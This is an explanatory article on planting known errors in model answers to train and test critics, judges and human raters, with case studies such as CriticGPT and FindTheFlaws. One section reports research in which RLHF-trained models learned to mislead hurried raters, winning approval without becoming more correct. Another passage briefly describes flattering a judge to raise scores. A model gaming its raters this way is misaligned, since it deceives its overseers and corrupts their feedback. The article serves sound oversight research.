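# Planting Subtle Errors in Model Outputs to Train and Test Critics and Raters

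## Why critics and raters need errors that are already known

To test or train reviewers, an experimenter can plant a defect in a piece of work, such as a computer program, a proof or a language model's answer, and record what the defect is and where it is. A reviewer who has not seen the record examines the work, and the experimenter compares the reviewer's findings with the record. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. Litvak could calculate the share of errors each system caught only because the total was known. The best single system caught 71 and the worst caught 30.

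The reviewer may be a person or a model. A critic is a language model that reads an answer and writes down what is wrong with it. A judge is a language model that gives an answer a score or a verdict of pass or fail. A rater is a person who scores, compares or reviews answers, usually for pay. A planted error is a defect that someone puts in an answer on purpose, and the injector is whoever puts it there. Tampering is editing an existing answer to contain a planted error. A reference error is the recorded description of a known defect, which the experimenter checks a critique against. A natural error is a mistake that a model or a person made while trying to be right.

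### How a missed error earns a reward

Much of the interest in planted errors comes from the use of reviewers' verdicts as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for turning a language model into a useful assistant, raters compare or score the model's answers. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' verdicts, since asking a person about every answer during training would cost too much. The language model is then adjusted so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. The raters are the only check on correctness in this process. If they overlook a certain kind of mistake, the reward model gives high scores to answers that contain it, and training makes such answers more common. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that as models become more accurate, their mistakes become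 subtler and harder for raters to spot.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed this on two tasks for which they had the right answers. In one, raters had three minutes to decide whether the model had picked the correct one of two answers to a question about a long passage. In the other, they had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Raters in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests available. After training, the share of programs that raters approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely changed. Among programs that were wrong both before and after training, approval rose by 18.3 points. On the reading questions, where the reward model was built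 from ratings of that same task, raters accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% afterwards.

The models were small and the raters were hurried, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere, but the mechanism is clear enough. Without the full set of tests (about 34 per problem) and the answer key, the researchers would have seen only the rise in approval, which would have looked like an improvement.

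### Three faults found, and how many missed?

Suppose a reviewer reads a long program and reports three faults, and a colleague confirms that all three are real. The reviewer's precision, the share of reports that are true, is 100%. The catch rate, the share of the program's faults that the reviewer reports, depends on how many faults there were. It is 100% if the program had three and 30% if it had ten. Nobody can calculate the catch rate from the review alone, because the review doesn't list the faults that the reviewer missed.

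*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 to find naturally occurring mistakes in published AI papers. Experts reviewed 316 of the mistakes it reported and found that 83.2% were genuine. That figure helps readers decide whether to believe one of the checker's reports, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

A second rater catches only some of the errors that a first rater misses. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) re-examined ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Raters saw the answers in which the paper's critic, CriticGPT, claimed to find a problem, together with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the rater agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique found such a problem in 6% of "flawless" answers.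 The comparison is loose, because the critic had already selected suspicious answers for the first group. Still, it suggests that agreement between two unaided raters doesn't prove an answer is free of errors.

### Where known errors come from

Measuring a reviewer's catch rate requires errors that are known independently of that reviewer. Researchers have obtained them by collecting natural errors that had already been caught, by planting errors, and by giving a model tasks on which it is likely to make unintentional mistakes.

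Collecting existing errors is the most direct method. McAleese and colleagues took programming answers from ChatGPT's rating pipeline that had received a low score and a clear complaint. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes SPOT, a scientific-reviewing benchmark of 91 errors from 83 manuscripts, all acknowledged by the manuscripts' own authors. Collecting requires expert labour and favours errors that somebody was able to notice. For the medical part of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. For 97 of the 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians arrived at the answer in the official key, so the researchers set those questions aside as unreliable. A collected list may also be incomplete. An expert going through SPOT cases found a genuine error in a unit of measurement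 that was not among the 91.

When errors are planted, the injector decides what will be wrong before anyone reviews the answer, so nobody has to discover the reference error. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) cites the lack of a record of errors in real papers as its reason for injecting errors into clean ones. However, planted errors may not resemble those a reviewer will meet in practice, and the work's original defects remain. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a study of models checking one another's work, each document received exactly five planted errors. Any finding that did not match one of the five counted as a false alarm, even if it correctly reported an original defect. The denominator of five is therefore an exact count of the planted errors but leaves out any original defects.

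The remaining approach is to choose tasks that models often fail and have experts mark every answer. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) did this with three tasks, one of which asked a model to invent a mathematical word problem that met several requirements at once. Across the three tasks, about 62% of GPT-4's answers contained errors, as did about 80% of those from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. Because experts marked good and bad answers alike, the collection does not depend on an earlier reader having complained. However, experts must check every answer, and researchers need new tasks whenever models become too good at the old ones. Fourteen annotators spent 90 hours on this collection of 900 answers, and Kamoi and colleagues had already found ordinary school arithmetic too easy to produce enough mistakes. They accepted the extra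 work because, in their view, artificial mistakes "cannot evaluate error detection in realistic settings".

### The inference from planted errors to natural ones

That objection concerns the main purpose of planting bugs, which is to learn how well a critic finds bugs that nobody planted. To infer this from results on planted bugs, an experimenter has to rely on five premises.

1. The planted defect is real, and the record describes it correctly. An injector who replaces a formula with an equivalent formula has planted nothing, and a reviewer who approves the result is right to do so. When the researchers behind *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* checked 40 of their injected errors by hand, they judged 33 valid, 2 not to be errors at all, and 5 ambiguous.

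2. The score measures detection, as opposed to guessing or over-reporting. A judge that fails every answer has a perfect catch rate, and a critic that lists forty complaints may name the planted error by luck. Guarding against this takes clean controls, which are answers without a planted error, and a count of the false alarm rate, the share of those clean answers that the reviewer reports as faulty. Litvak's 71 out of 100 comes without any measure of false positives.

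3. The edit leaves no trace that gives it away. If an altered sentence is stiffer than its neighbours, a reviewer can point to it without understanding what is wrong with it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark of contradictions that a language model wrote into scientific papers, acknowledges that unnatural wording may make them easier to recognise, and its makers asked people to judge whether 50 of them read naturally. Another check is the sham edit, a change of wording that leaves the answer correct. A reviewer who objects to sham edits is reacting to the editing.

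4. Planted errors are hard in the way that natural ones are. Equal difficulty on average would not be enough. A flipped sign in an equation and a misread question might escape the same share of reviewers for quite different reasons, and a reviewer could be good at one and poor at the other. Litvak describes the relation between the 100 planted errors and the errors in real papers as unknown.

5. What is learned on planted errors carries over. In testing, the experimenter learns how good a reviewer is and expects the ranking or the score to hold in ordinary use. In training, a critic acquires a skill on tampered answers and then has to apply it to untouched ones. The obstacle in both cases is distribution shift, a difference between the cases on which someone trained or tested the reviewer and the cases it meets later.

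The conclusion is that a reviewer who does well on planted errors will do well on natural ones.

An experimenter can check some of the premises with the altered answers, some clean ones and a few sham edits, by auditing the records, counting false alarms and looking for traces of editing. To compare the difficulty of planted and natural errors, or to test whether skill learned on planted errors carries over to natural ones, the experimenter also needs a set of natural errors. Planted errors were introduced because such sets were too expensive or too incomplete to rely on.

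### Origins

The practice of planting errors is older than language models. In 1970 the computer scientist Gerald Weinberg proposed hiding known bugs in programs to train, motivate and assess the programmers who had to find them. He took the idea from air defence, where a surveillance system showed radar operators artificial aircraft to keep them alert through long shifts with little to see. He conceded that simulated bugs were less realistic than simulated aircraft. Harlan Mills of IBM soon used seeded faults to estimate how many real ones remained in a program. Medical researchers later tried the method on journal referees. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes one experiment in which referees found on average 2.6 of the nine major errors planted in reports of clinical trials.

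Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI brought deliberate flaws into research on critics in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models on human examples to summarise some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to critique such summaries. To test whether the critiques helped, they asked raters to list everything wrong with a summary, either unaided or with eight of the model's critiques on the screen. The summaries came from the model, from a person doing the task honestly, or from that same person trying to mislead, with a flaw meant to be hard to detect. Six raters worked on each question, one for each combination of summary and condition, and no rater saw a text twice.

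Assisted raters wrote about 50% more critiques than raters working alone. On the model's own summaries, they found something to criticise in 78% of cases, against 54% for unassisted raters. But raters who see eight suggestions may accept some bad ones, and nobody can run a test to check a critique of a summary. Saunders and colleagues therefore had the writers of the misleading summaries record the critique that each hidden flaw deserved, usually one per summary, and later check whether other raters had found it. Unassisted raters found the intended flaw 27% of the time and assisted raters 45%, each with a margin of about 5 points. The writers also judged the other critiques, and considered 73% valid without assistance and 71% with it, so the extra critiques were mostly valid.

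This is modest evidence by later standards. The person who planted the flaw also decided whether someone else had found it, and the critic had learned from the same pool of raters it was now assisting. Saunders and colleagues listed the lack of ground truth first among their limitations, because a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one. They also ran their critics on artificial tasks such as six-digit addition, where a short program could identify the wrong digit with certainty, but few tasks that people want critics for can be checked that way. The study used deliberate flaws only as a check and trained its critics on ordinary model answers. Two years later, McAleese and colleagues made tampering the main source of a critic's training data.

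## What counts as a planted error, and what makes one subtle

A planted error is useful only if it is a real one, and an edit can fall short of that in several ways. Consider this answer to someone asking how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) an adult can take:

> Take two 500 mg tablets up to four times in 24 hours, leaving at least four hours between doses. Don't combine them with other medicines that contain paracetamol. If you take warfarin, ask your doctor before using paracetamol every day, because regular use can strengthen warfarin's effect. The most you should take in 24 hours is eight tablets.

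Suppose an answer says to take two tablets four times a day, up to a daily limit of eight, and an injector changes "eight" to "ten". This is a valid planted error because it meets five conditions. The original was correct at that point, and the edit makes it wrong. The fault matters to the user, who might take too much. A reviewer can find it from the answer alone, since the stated dose adds up to eight tablets a day. The injector's record ("the daily limit contradicts the dose in the first sentence") describes the fault accurately.

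### Edits that change nothing

Changing "500 mg" to "0.5 g" alters the text but not the advice, so it doesn't plant an error. Software engineers face the same problem in mutation testing, which checks how good a program's tests are. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing "equals" with "does not equal" in a condition, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it has "killed" the altered program, or mutant. An equivalent mutant behaves like the original on every input, so no test can kill it. *Exploring Code Analysis* (2023) contrasts swapping the two numbers in a + b, which leaves the sum unchanged, with changing < to <=, which moves a boundary.

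Equivalence also depends on the surrounding code. In an example from *Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021), replacing "add one" with "subtract one" changes the output of one short procedure but has no effect on another. No general method can identify every equivalent mutant because, as *Using Constraints for Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2012) explains, deciding whether two programs behave alike is undecidable.

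Equivalent mutants are common. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that they make up between 4% and 39% of all mutants. Language models may produce more of them than older tools do. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write privacy bugs into existing code. A quarter of the mutants were trivially equivalent to the original, compared with an overall rate of 10% to 15% for rule-based tools.

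A failed test shows that an edit changed a program's behaviour, but the new behaviour may be acceptable. *LLMorpheus* (2024), which presents a tool that generates mutants with language models, reports that it was sometimes unclear whether a change in behaviour made the program wrong by its developers' standards. To show that an edit has made an answer wrong, the injector therefore needs to know what the answer was supposed to do.

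*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* used a second model to decide which edits to scientific papers counted as errors. The model rejected cosmetic edits, such as synonyms or a renamed summation index. It kept an edit only if the new text contradicted something specific in the paper or was itself a methodological flaw. Some faulty records still got through. In one type of failure, the injector was meant to change the size of a number such as 5 × 10⁻⁶ but replaced only part of it, leaving a garbled expression with two exponents. The paper then contained a visible error that differed from the recorded one.

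### Originals with faults of their own

Errors are often planted in answers that nobody has fully checked. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted errors in medical answers written by OpenAI's o3 model without first checking that the answers were clinically sound. They later ran an automated fact-checker on a sample of 380 pairs of original and altered answers. It flagged unsupported claims in 55.3% of the originals, and the researchers could not say how many of those flags were correct.

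How much it matters that the original has flaws depends on the reviewer's task. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine learning papers and made a copy of each with one methodological flaw. Models had to choose the sounder proposal in each of 1,858 pairs. The originals didn't have to be flawless, because both versions shared any other weaknesses. But when a reviewer lists the flaws in a single answer, correct reports of original flaws can count as false alarms.

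In both kinds of task, the original has to be right at the point of the edit. If the paracetamol answer had wrongly given the limit as ten tablets, an injector who changed it to eight would have recorded a correction as an error. An edit can also introduce errors that the injector didn't intend. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), a benchmark of errors in financial documents, five experts removed planted errors that might have introduced others.

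### Deleted facts

If the injector deletes the warning about other medicines that contain paracetamol, the answer has an error of omission, even though every remaining sentence is true. Farrow and colleagues use the term for medical answers that leave out a critical step, such as an instruction or a safeguard.

Every answer leaves out many true facts, so an omission is an error only if the user needed the missing fact. Comparing the answer with the original shows what the injector removed, but someone still has to judge whether the removal made the answer worse. The warfarin sentence, for instance, matters only to people who take warfarin. Because an omission adds no false statement to the answer, the reviewer has to work out what a good answer would contain.

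Omissions are also awkward to score. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* counts an error as found only if the reviewer's comment quotes the altered passage, and a deleted sentence leaves no passage to quote. *When Does a Second Model Help?* includes missing content among its five error types. Its records store the original text and the correct answer alongside the error's location, so the scorer can compare a report with them.

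### Errors that involve several passages

The word "ten" in the paracetamol answer is wrong partly because it conflicts with the first sentence. A reviewer might notice the mismatch but conclude that the first sentence is the mistaken one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) includes contradictions between a paper's abstract and its body among its planted errors, and the same can happen with those. Unless the record of the error covers both passages, a scorer may count a useful report as a miss.

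A careful injector might also change "four times" to "five times" so that the two numbers agree. This makes the error harder to find, because a reviewer who doesn't know the safe limit has nothing in the answer to check it against. Whether the reviewer can find it depends on what they know and what they are allowed to look up. Ebadian and colleagues kept an item only if a reader could detect the flaw from the proposal and its research context, without consulting the source paper.

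In a calculation, one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong, so Recchia and colleagues asked experts to make sure that each flawed science solution had one clear first error. A significant mistake can also leave the final answer correct, as it did in four of the 95 mathematical and scientific solutions that a model corrupted for the same project. Such a mistake still matters to a student learning the method or a reviewer checking the reasoning, though not to someone who needs only the final number.

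### What "subtle" means

An error is subtle if a reviewer with the knowledge and information to recognise it is still likely to miss it. The reviewer should agree that it is wrong once someone points it out. Subtlety therefore depends on who is reading and how much time they have. Small edits to the paracetamol answer can illustrate four other properties that are easy to confuse with subtlety.

| Edit | Property | Reason |
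|---|---|---|
| "eight tablets" becomes "ten tablets" | Subtle | Any adult can multiply two by four, but the numbers are several sentences apart. |
| "tablets" becomes "tabelts" | Trivial | The spelling is wrong, but nobody would act differently. |
| "strengthen warfarin's effect" becomes "weaken warfarin's effect" | Obscure | A pharmacist may notice at once, while most people could read it ten times and see nothing wrong. |
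| "at least four hours" becomes "at least six hours" | Ambiguous | The advice is more cautious, and experts could disagree about whether it is worse. |
| "eight tablets" becomes "eighty tablets" | Severe | The dose could kill, but few readers would miss the mistake. |

An error can have more than one of these properties. A limit of ten tablets a day, for example, is both harmful and easy to miss. Zubeldia and colleagues put severity and ease of detection on a single scale, whose three levels of severity are "subtle", "clear" and "blatant". Among their general errors, a typo is subtle and a contradiction between abstract and body is blatant. But a typo may be easy to see and not worth mentioning, and a reader can miss a contradiction if its two halves are ten pages apart. On average, almost every system they tested caught more errors towards the blatant end. This result doesn't show whether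 the systems overlooked the subtle errors or noticed some and left them out as unimportant.

Severe errors can also be hard to detect. In Farrow and colleagues' study, clinicians all agreed that some types of planted error, including wrong doses, could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. These were among the errors that automated scoring detected least well.

Ambiguous errors are the hardest to separate from subtle ones, because reviewers miss both. Ebadian and colleagues asked people with graduate training in machine learning to check 210 of their items. These validators judged 93% of the items valid when at least two of the three strongest models had answered correctly, but only 66% when all three had answered incorrectly. For most of the rejected items, they agreed that the edit had changed the experiment but not that it had clearly made it worse. Some saw the edit as a reasonable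 alternative or a trade-off.

Each item had only one validator, but the pattern is a reason for caution about adversarial filtering, which keeps only the planted errors that a chosen critic misses. This filtering makes a test harder partly by collecting edits that aren't clearly errors. Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of their whole benchmark is valid. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, human checkers accepted 90% of one model's errors and 97% of another's.

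Experts may also agree that something is wrong but disagree about whether it matters. Farrow and colleagues had two clinical reviewers judge whether the error in each of 117 altered answers would change diagnosis or treatment. The two agreed in 69% of cases. Much of the disagreement concerned errors such as an invented study, which may make a patient more confident in the advice without changing the advice. Leaving out four such error types raised agreement to 84%.

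Instructions to injectors can mix subtle errors with obscure ones. Recchia and colleagues asked science experts for "subtle" errors that could fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet and use a calculator. A non-expert who reads closely may still miss a chemistry error because they don't know the subject, while a chemist may see it immediately. Such errors are more useful for studying how non-experts can supervise work beyond their knowledge than for measuring how carefully someone reads.

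### Mislabelled data, attacks on judges and mutation testing

In mislabelled data, the answer is unchanged but its label is wrong. For example, an exam key might list the wrong option, so that a correct answer counts as a mistake. A failed attempt to plant an error also produces a mislabelled example. If the injector changes "500 mg" to "0.5 g" and records an error, the label is wrong because the two amounts are equal.

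Someone attacking a judge tries to raise an answer's score without improving the answer, for example by adding "leading pharmacologists agree" to the paracetamol advice or by flattering the judge. Such attacks test whether style sways the judge, whereas a planted error tests whether the judge notices a fault. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) similarly separates edits that should lower an answer's score from "score-invariant" edits, which should not lower it and which work as sham edits.

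Mutation testing plants faults in a program to evaluate a set of tests, which run the program and check only its behaviour. A person or model reading the same code may overlook a fault that makes it crash, or object to a line that works. When the tests miss a planted fault, the tester can write a new test. Foster and colleagues had a model do this for faults that Meta's existing tests missed, and obtained 571 additional tests. Their results don't show whether a programmer reading the code would have noticed the faults.

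### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws*, the collection by Recchia and colleagues, contains natural and introduced errors across five datasets, with expert annotations.

The errors in Adversarial MedQA are natural. GPT-4 answered 319 medical exam questions and explained its reasoning, and the researchers chose the questions so that 80% of its answers were wrong. Two clinicians evaluated each explanation without seeing the answer key. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did poorly on this set. The clinician who reviewed every question agreed with the model on 58% of these, down from 69% on the earlier questions, and agreed with the key more often. The other clinicians, who split the second review of each explanation among themselves, showed no significant change.

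CELS covers contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Two models each argued for both possible answers to 113 questions, so half of the 452 arguments defended the wrong answer. The errors in those arguments are neither clearly natural nor clearly planted, because the models were told to defend a wrong answer but not where to put an error. Experts marked the arguments sentence by sentence. About 18% of the 4,843 sentences drew an objection from only one reviewer, and the researchers excluded these from scoring as ambiguous.

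The other three datasets contain introduced errors:

- For Modified TheoremQA, GPT-4 corrupted expert-written solutions to problems in mathematics, science and finance. The researchers checked each error, its location and its description. They kept 95 of 187 questions, discarding some because the original solution was itself mistaken or too brief to verify.
- For GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions to advanced science questions. Experts, most of them with doctorates, revised 165 of the 198 drafts.
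- For Python650, GPT-4 put bugs into working programs. The researchers ran tests to confirm each bug and kept 325 programs whose bugs GPT-4 then failed to detect. They added 325 correct programs as clean controls, and later removed two problems. Two programmers judged each program and also criticised model-written arguments about whether it worked.

Recchia and colleagues asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 whether an answer was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it. Another model compared their explanations with the experts' descriptions. The table gives the share of flawed answers (or sentences, for CELS) in which the best model identified the recorded error.

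| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Natural | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| CELS, surgery | Arguments for assigned answers | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |
| CELS, law | Arguments for assigned answers | 81.9% | 58.7% (one expert) |
| CELS, Lojban | Arguments for assigned answers | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
| Modified TheoremQA | Introduced by a model | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, also shown the correct solution) |
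| GPQA Diamond Plus | Introduced by a model, revised by experts | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, also shown the correct solution) |

Recognizing that an answer is flawed proved easier than identifying the error. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. Some of the failures may be due to how the errors were recorded, since o3 disagreed with the experts about the first error in about a fifth of cases, even with the correct solution beside the flawed one.

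The best model and the programmers could both tell Python650's buggy programs from its correct ones almost perfectly. The dataset also includes arguments in which GPT-4 reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. These flaws were GPT-4's own mistakes rather than planted errors. The best model identified the recorded flaw in 40.1% of these cases, and human experts did so in 26.4%. Recchia and colleagues suggest that a correct conclusion makes bad reasoning harder to notice. They add that some of the flaws may have been ambiguous, given the low agreement among experts.

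We can't tell from these scores whether natural errors are harder to find than planted ones. Adversarial MedQA has only natural errors, while Modified TheoremQA and GPQA Diamond Plus have only planted ones, so a difference in scores could come from the subject. Python650 has both kinds, but the planted errors are in programs and the natural ones are in arguments about programs.

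## Errors planted by people

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4 that reviews code, mostly on bugs that people had planted. They paid contractors to insert the bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. The contractors came from the pool of raters who produced ChatGPT's training data, and reported a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the programs. Models have since become much better at writing and reviewing code, so CriticGPT's scores are now mainly of historical interest. The study remains useful because the researchers tested one critic on both planted and natural bugs and reported where its performance differed.

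### How a contractor planted a bug

Most of the programs came from ChatGPT's answers to real requests. The researchers selected answers in which at least half of the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code in each. A contractor then worked through four steps.

1. Edit the code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. Describe the bug as if they had just found it in a code review. This description became the reference error.
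3. Have a critic review the altered code three times, and check that it misses the bug at least once. If it doesn't, plant a trickier bug.
4. Compare four critiques of the altered code, three of them by models and one made from the contractor's own description.

The third step is a weak form of adversarial filtering. If the critic catches a bug 90% of the time and its three attempts are independent, it will miss the bug at least once in only 27% of trials (1 − 0.9³), so the contractor will usually have to try again. A bug that the critic catches half the time will pass in 87.5% of trials. The rule keeps out bugs that the critic catches nearly every time and lets in most others. The researchers did not strictly enforce it, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and themselves. They also replaced the contractors' critic twice during the project, so many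 of the bugs in the training data had to get past ChatGPT and many others had to get past an early CriticGPT.

In the fourth step, contractors used scales from 1 to 7 to rate whether each critique named the planted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or a fake problem, how concise it was, and how good it was overall. The form did not show who wrote each critique, but contractors could presumably recognise their own. They rated their own critiques more generously than independent raters did, though they occasionally conceded that a model's was better. When testing the finished critic, the researchers made sure that nobody rated their own critiques.

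The researchers give the size of the training set in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Dividing each group's total tokens by its average answer length gives about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 untouched ones. The tampered answers were about a quarter longer on average, so the two groups may have differed in more than the planted bugs.

### A planted bug next to an unrecorded one

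To illustrate the procedure, McAleese and colleagues show a request for a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists. The answer, before tampering, contains two functions. The first, `n_lists`, returns `[ [] for _ in range(n) ]`, which creates *n* separate empty lists. The second, `reverse_list`, returns `input_list[:-1:]`, where `input_list` is whatever list the user supplies. The contractor changes the last line of the first function to this:

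```python
return [ [] ] * n
```

The new version looks tidier, but it creates one empty list and refers to it *n* times, because multiplying a list in Python doesn't copy what is inside it. If a shop's program used these lists to store three customers' orders, adding milk to the first order would add it to all three. The code can seem to work at first because, with *n* set to 3, both versions display three empty lists, and a test that only counts the lists will pass. The Python documentation says this same expression "often haunts new Python programmers". The contractor correctly explained that the code creates multiple references to one list, so a change to any of them affects them all.

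The contractor leaves the second function alone, but it is faulty too. Judging by its name, it should reverse a list. In Python, the three positions between the square brackets set where to start, where to stop and how far to move each time. The function uses `[:-1:]`, which starts at the beginning, stops just before the last item and moves forward one item at a time, so given the letters a, b and c, it returns a and b. The second colon should come before the `-1`, since the expression that reverses a list is `[::-1]`, as another page of the Python documentation confirms.

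This may be only a mistake in the illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often ChatGPT's original code had bugs. But it shows how an unrecorded error can affect the ratings. A critique that reports only the faulty `reverse_list` identifies a real bug but gets no credit for finding the planted one. The contractor can reward it elsewhere on the form only if they verify the claim. If they assume the original code was sound, they may mark the report as a fake problem and rank the critique last. Training on that ranking would discourage the critic from reporting real bugs.

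### Why not use ordinary answers?

Saunders and colleagues had trained their critics on ordinary model answers. McAleese and colleagues used answers with planted bugs instead, for four reasons. Without a known bug, a contractor comparing two critiques may prefer the better-written one, so a critic can win comparisons without finding more bugs. The contractor may also be unable to tell whether an obscure complaint is true, and may overlook a serious bug if every critique does. Finally, many ordinary answers have no serious bug, so a critic can learn little from critiques of them.

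A contractor who has just planted a bug in a program knows at least one bug that every critique of the program should mention. Tampering also changes only a few lines of an answer ChatGPT wrote. The researchers could instead have used an existing collection of bugs, but its code might have looked quite unlike ChatGPT's.

Raters agreed more when they had a reference error. They agreed more about whether a critique named the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a fake problem. When two raters compared the same pair of critiques for overall quality, they often disagreed on ordinary low-rated answers with no recorded bug, but agreed significantly more on answers with a planted bug and its description. The description may not explain the whole improvement, because the bugs also differed between the two sets. The planted bugs were more severe than natural ones that raters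 had caught, and a severe bug can make it easier to choose between two critiques.

The researchers also trained critics without any tampered answers. These critics did much worse at finding both planted and natural bugs, which suggests that training on planted bugs also helps critics find natural ones. The researchers suspected that raters' disagreements about untampered answers had produced a worse reward model.

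This is weaker evidence than it may seem. GPT-4 did the scoring by imitating the human evaluation, and the researchers did not follow up with human raters. Leaving out the tampered answers also removed the reference errors, a supply of difficult bugs and, unless the researchers replaced them, more than half of the training examples. The result supports the whole procedure, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from planting bugs and how much from recording them. A critic trained on natural bugs with equally good descriptions would have been a more informative comparison.

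### Results on planted and natural bugs

The researchers trained CriticGPT by RLHF, with a reward model that predicted the contractors' overall rankings of critiques. They tested this version, called "RL only", and another that added a search for each program it reviewed. The search repeatedly makes the critic quote another passage and comment on it, even where it would otherwise have stopped. It produces 28 candidate critiques and chooses one by the reward model's score plus an adjustable bonus for each passage criticised. A larger bonus leads to longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false or trivial complaints. At the standard setting, the critic commented on an average of four passages per program.

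In code with planted bugs, CriticGPT caught far more of the bugs than contractors did, and raters preferred its critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code and consult manuals. McAleese and colleagues attribute their lower catch rate mainly to shorter reviews, then to unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and last to the difficulty of the bugs. ChatGPT, with no special training as a critic, also caught many more planted bugs than the contractors. Comparing it with CriticGPT may be slightly unfair to ChatGPT if the test included bugs that contractors had kept because ChatGPT missed them.

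The natural bugs, which the researchers call "human detected" bugs, were ones that raters had already caught during ordinary work on ChatGPT. For these bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to contractors' in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. In 60.4% of comparisons, they preferred critiques written by contractors with CriticGPT's help to those written by contractors alone. The reported margins of two to three points are 69% confidence intervals. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide but still entirely above 50% for all three results.

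The critic's advantage over people extended to natural bugs but was much smaller than on planted ones. Part of the drop may be due to the contractors, who wrote better reviews when the bugs were easier. The percentages also measure preference, which depends on more than catching bugs. OpenAI attributes CriticGPT's lead over ChatGPT partly to fewer trivial complaints and fewer invented problems.

Another comparison isolates the effect of the training data somewhat better. The ChatGPT in these tests had received more training than CriticGPT, so the researchers trained another version on ordinary ChatGPT data with a budget closer to CriticGPT's. On detected bugs, the RL-only CriticGPT had higher precision and a higher catch rate than this version. But the difference can't be attributed to the planted bugs alone, because CriticGPT's reward model had also learned from ordinary ChatGPT data and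 from critiques of untouched answers, and CriticGPT's reinforcement learning consisted only of writing critiques.

CriticGPT still invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique often deleted some of its comments and seldom added their own. Their final critiques were more comprehensive than those of contractors working alone, and had fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own. But some errors got through, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes gave wrong labels after seeing a problem the critic invented.

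### How the two sets of bugs differed

Raters judged the planted bugs more severe than the detected ones. Contractors also found them harder, since they less often wrote a comprehensive critique of a program with a planted bug. The instructions plausibly explain both differences, because the contractors were trying to plant serious bugs that a critic would miss, whereas ChatGPT's task had been to write a working program.

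The RL-only critic seems to have adapted to the planted bugs. Its performance relative to ChatGPT's was better on planted bugs than on detected ones, and on detected bugs its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. This distribution shift occurred within a single project, even though the same company's model wrote all the programs and the same pool of people did the rating.

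The contractors' descriptions may have contributed. Each covered only what the contractor had planted, and contractors tended to rate these descriptions generously. A reward model trained on those ratings could learn to favor critiques that name only one or two bugs of the kind contractors like to plant. The researchers point to the critic's greater caution, which raised its precision but lowered its catch rate, and to its having had less training than ChatGPT. Adding the search improved results on both sets of bugs, so the critic could evidently still find some of the problems it had stopped mentioning.

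McAleese and colleagues call the distribution of planted bugs "quite different" from that of natural model errors. They suggest training models to plant the bugs, hoping the results would look more like the errors models make by accident.

Bugs planted by people can be easier for a model to fix than errors models make on their own. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) compared bugs from four sources in the same 127 programming tasks. For one source, annotators made one to four small edits to a correct program, imitating developers' mistakes such as a wrong constant or a forgotten special case. For another, annotators edited programs that a model had already gotten wrong. The other two sources were two models' unedited failed attempts at the tasks. Judging by the improvements the paper reports, its best repair model fixed about 51% of the bugs that annotators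 had worked on, but only about 22% of the models' unedited errors.

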